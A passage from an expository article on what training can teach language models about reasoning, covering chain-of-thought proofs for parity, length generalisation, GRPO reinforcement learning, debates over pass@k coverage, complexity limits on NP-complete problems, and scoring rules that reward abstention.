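4. The weights of the right pair therefore grow faster than the others. The difference shrinks only like 1/m² as the number m of earlier tokens grows, instead of exponentially.
5. Once attention has settled on the pair, its output is their average, which is 1, 0 or −1. A fixed function in the network turns 1 and −1 into 1, and 0 into −1, which gives the product.

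Whoever prepares these chains must already know which bits matter. The proofs therefore show that a model can learn a procedure from demonstrations, which is a weaker result than showing that it can discover the procedure from questions and answers alone.

### Extending short chains to longer problems

A model trained on short chains also has to handle longer problems. Huang and colleagues proved how far a one-layer transformer's solution extends to longer problems on tasks where a list of moves changes a state. How far it extends depends on how many moves lead from one state to another.

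How far a model's solution extends beyond the training length depends on how many different moves produce the same change of position. On a clock with six positions, only one turn takes the hand from 2 to 5. For tasks like this, training on problems of a fixed length is enough to solve problems of length d^c, where d is the maximum length in the proof and c is a constant between 0 and 1. When the task is to follow one cup among five, however, 24 of the 120 possible rearrangements move it from place 2 to place 5. This ambiguity spreads the model's attention over irrelevant moves, and the solution extends only to a constant multiple of the training length.

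Huang and colleagues proved that self-training can overcome this limit. The model solves problems twice as long as those it trained on, then trains on its own chains of thought. Each round doubles the length, so ten rounds increase it about a thousandfold. In their experiments, after several rounds the model did as well on the five-object task as on the clock-like task. The method works only if the model already answers reliably at the doubled length, because otherwise it trains on its own mistakes.

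### Errors and shifts in the training chains

The parity proofs assume that every step in the training chains is correct and that the training inputs resemble the test inputs. Yin and colleagues studied what happens when either assumption fails.

They found that training can tolerate errors in only a small share of the chains, of order 1/k, where k is the number of relevant bits. The pattern of errors also matters, because if two of the three values in a step have the wrong sign in the same example, the errors cancel and don't affect the training signal.

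To shift the inputs, Yin and colleagues made all the bits random with probability ρ. Otherwise, they made the relevant bits all +1 or all −1 and left only the others random. Chain-of-thought training worked worse as ρ fell, and at ρ = 0 it could not succeed. In that case, the relevant bits are always equal, so any two of them multiply to 1 and every step in every chain is 1. The data then do not show which two tokens each step should multiply, and a model trained on them has no basis for handling random bits. In the terms used here, this failure is due to missing information.

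Yin and colleagues also claim that on mildly shifted data, a one-layer transformer trained without a chain of thought predicts the parity correctly on every input after a single update. This seems impossible with the fixed function they define if the parity depends on more than two bits. When all the bits are +1, their weighted average is 1. Flipping any relevant bit must reverse the answer, which requires an average near 0, so each relevant bit must carry about half the total weight, and only two bits can do so. The update may find the relevant bits without computing their parity, so it is doubtful that chain of thought does worse than answering directly. The result that shifted data harm chain-of-thought training does not depend on this claim.

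### Learning from right-or-wrong rewards

Writing out correct steps for every training question takes a lot of work. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own solutions, and a verifier gives each final answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the successful solutions more probable.

A widely used version, called GRPO, samples a group of answers to each question. To score each answer, it subtracts the group's average reward from the answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one answer in eight is right, it scores 2.65 and each wrong one scores −0.38. Training raises the probability of answers with positive scores and lowers the probability of those with negative scores.

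Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that if every answer in the group is wrong, every score is zero. The rewards then provide no information for training on that question. How often this happens depends on the success probability p(x).

| p(x) | All 8 attempts fail | All 10,000 attempts fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 43% | practically never |
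| 0.01 | 92% | practically never |
| 0.001 | 99.2% | 0.005% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 99.999% | 99% |

If the model answers question x correctly with probability p(x) = 10⁻⁶, the chance that 10,000 attempts all fail is (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000 ≈ e^(−0.01), or about 99%. Rewards therefore cannot directly correct errors on questions where the right answer has negligible probability. But the model uses the same weights for all questions, so training on easier ones may raise p(x) on harder ones until some attempts succeed.

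### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per question. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and usually overtook them as the number of attempts grew. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found a similar pattern on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition.

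| Study | Base model and test | pass@1, before → after | pass@256, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, Omni-MATH | 10.2% → 28.3% | 69.1% → 63.9% |
| Yue and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 34.5% → 76.3% | 96.2% → 95.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, AIME | 10.3% → 19.8% | 61.6% → 61.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, AIME | 19.8% → 28.3% | 68.3% → 66.8% |

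Yue and colleagues found that a Qwen2.5-7B model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once before reinforcement learning and 19 afterwards, all of them among the original 23. Lucky guesses do not explain the base models' coverage, meaning the share of problems they solve at least once. One base model produced at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of the 25 hardest GSM8K questions it got right. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what current reinforcement learning can achieve. Distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's solutions, raised coverage above the base model's.

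*ProRL* (2025), which introduced a method for longer reinforcement learning with measures to keep the answers varied, argues instead that this pattern appears mainly in subjects where the base model was already well trained, and that reinforcement learning can substantially expand abilities elsewhere. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tested ProRL's models with up to 16,384 samples per question. Four of ProRL's authors took part in the study.

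Their results give each side some support. The second ProRL model solved 48 questions that its base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model had solved. Both solved another 2,388. Some of these gains and losses must be due to chance, because two runs of the same model would solve slightly different questions. But chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so it does not explain the imbalance. An earlier ProRL model stayed ahead of its base model on a few tasks, including one on graph colouring, up to the largest number of samples tested. On another graph-colouring task, it answered 96% of questions correctly in one attempt, compared with 12% for the base model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts.

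Controlled experiments show more clearly what retraining changes. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a small Qwen model arithmetic modulo 11 with made-up symbols for the numbers. Some problems asked for the result of a series of operations, and others for the starting number. They first trained three versions of the model on worked solutions of two to five steps, one with forward reasoning, one with backward reasoning and one with a random mixture of both. All three reached about 80% accuracy. After reinforcement learning on problems of six to nine steps, the forward model levelled off at about 60% and the backward model at about 50%, while the mixed model reached at least 95%.

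Reinforcement learning reduced both a learning limit and execution errors, since the mixed model had learned to choose the right method for each type of problem and made fewer mistakes in carrying it out. No new method appeared in any of the runs. *OMEGA* (2025), a test of mathematical generalisation, reports a similar limit. Reinforcement learning greatly improved separate skills, but models usually failed on problems that combined two of them, and accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy. Krishnamurthy and colleagues cite other experiments in which models learned to chain skills, and regard this as an improvement of existing methods, though whether it counts as a new ability is partly a matter of definition.

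Outside guidance can raise coverage. In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues chose 20 problems that a model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts, trained it on a teacher's solutions to them, and then continued with reinforcement learning. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The gain cannot be credited to reinforcement learning alone, because the teacher supplied methods that the model might never have found on its own.

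Coverage can also understate what a model has learned. Zhang and colleagues let a base model write solutions but replaced its next token with the trained model's choice wherever the two differed. Replacing about 4% of the tokens recovered 90.5% of the trained model's gain in single-attempt accuracy. At 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems, more than either model alone, although its lead over the base model could be due to chance. The particular replacements mattered, because a fixed rule that inserted the word "Wait" lowered single-attempt accuracy from 10% to 4.5%.

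Part of the dispute comes from measuring ability with a limited number of samples, so whether an answer counts as "new" after training depends on how many samples are allowed. If a model has a probability p(x) = 1/1,000 of answering a question correctly on each attempt, it has a 77% chance of failing all of 256 attempts. If training then raises p(x) to 1/2, the model seems to have gained an ability, although it could already produce the answer.

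Raising p(x) from 1/1,000 to 1/2 is a large improvement for someone who takes a single answer. This change can remove a systematic error or make it random. The lost coverage matters more for a system that samples many answers and has a good verifier.

### Why no training solves NP-complete problems at every size

Training can use far more computing time than the model has when it answers a question. P ≠ NP does not by itself rule out storing the results of that work in the weights and then solving an NP-complete problem quickly. The conjecture concerns a single program for all input sizes, whereas developers could train a different model for each size. If the number of weights and the length of the output grow only polynomially with the input size, such a series of models can solve only problems in P/poly.

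Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved in 1980 that if P/poly contained NP, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose that small circuits could decide, at every size, whether a formula has a solution. They could then also find one. Set the first variable to true and ask whether the rest still has a solution. If it doesn't, set the variable to false. Then do the same for the next variable. A formula with 100 variables takes about 100 questions.
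2. The second level of the hierarchy includes statements of the form "for every x, there is a y that passes a certain quick check". An example is "for every opening move, there is a reply that wins at once".
3. Finding y for a given x is a problem in NP, so a small circuit could do it. The statement is therefore true exactly when there is a small circuit that produces a passing y for every x. A faulty circuit cannot make a false statement look true, because the quick check would reject its output for some x.
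4. This replaces "for every x, there is a y" with "there is a circuit such that for every x". Higher levels of the hierarchy add more alternations between "for every" and "there is", but repeating the exchange reduces them all to two.

Unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, no series of polynomial-size models can correctly decide the satisfiability of every formula of every size, however long the models are trained and whatever data they are trained on. Chains of thought of polynomial length do not change this, and neither does random sampling, since P/poly contains BPP. The assumption that the hierarchy does not collapse is stronger than P ≠ NP, because P = NP would collapse the whole hierarchy.

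The theorem rules out only solving every formula at every size. It allows one model to solve every formula up to some size, or a series of models to solve nearly all formulas at every size, so training may still improve results on the inputs that people care about.

### What training can improve on intractable tasks

A model can learn heuristics that work on common inputs, such as one delivery company's routes. For problems in NP, a program can check each proposed solution, so reinforcement learning does not need solved examples. The model must still sometimes find a correct solution during training, and the heuristics may stop working if the inputs change.

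Training can also aim for good approximate answers. A reward based on solution quality gives some guidance even when no attempt is optimal. If eight attempts at a knapsack problem reach between 80% and 95% of the best known value, the better ones get a higher reward, while a reward for the exact optimum would give them all zero. The solution quality that training can reach depends on whether the problem is easy to approximate, like knapsack, or hard, like maximum clique.

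A third option is to train the model to call a solver such as MiniSat, which solved the 3-SAT formulas that language models failed to solve. To schedule exams, a model could translate the clashes into a formula, pass it to the solver and turn the result back into a timetable. The model then needs to do only the translation, which it can learn from examples, instead of a long search. The solver may still take exponential time on some formulas, and if the model mistranslates the clashes, an answer that is correct for the formula may be wrong for the exams. A program can check a proposed timetable against the original list of clashes. The answer "no timetable exists" is harder to check, because even a valid proof shows only that the translated formula has no solution.

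### Rewarding "I don't know"

If the solver runs out of time or no suitable method exists, the best response may be to abstain. Ordinary marking discourages this, since a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, while a guess might score 1. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use this right-or-wrong marking. Right-or-wrong rewards during training create the same incentive to guess.

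Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer is right with probability p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t, so the model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds the stated threshold.

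| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score, p = 0.6 | Expected score, p = 0.8 | Expected score, p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3 | −1 | 0.5 |

At t = 0.75, a model with an 80% chance of being right should answer, and one with a 60% chance should abstain. The paper gives the penalty at this threshold as 2, but the formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.

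The same rule could serve as a reward in reinforcement learning, where it would provide a training signal even on questions that the model never answers correctly. Suppose that six of eight attempts are wrong and two are "I don't know". Under right-or-wrong marking, all eight rewards are 0, so they provide no signal. With t = 0.5, wrong answers get −1 and abstentions get 0. The average is −0.75, and GRPO normalizes the rewards to 1.73 for each abstention and −0.58 for each wrong answer, which makes abstention more likely on that question. But if all eight attempts are wrong answers, the rewards are equal, so there is again no signal.

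Training a model to abstain can replace wrong answers with "I don't know", though it does not make an intractable task feasible. A model predicting the next bit of a secure pseudorandom sequence can do no better than p = 0.5, so it loses one point per question on average if it answers at t = 0.75.

To abstain on the right questions, a model has to estimate its chance of answering correctly. Kalai and colleagues report that base models often do this well, but further training can make them worse at it, as happened when OpenAI applied reinforcement learning to GPT-4. Systematic errors make the estimate harder, because a model that gives the same wrong answer every time may look certain. If a model estimates a 95% chance of being correct on each of a group of questions but gets only 60% right, it will answer them all at t = 0.9 and lose three points per question on average.
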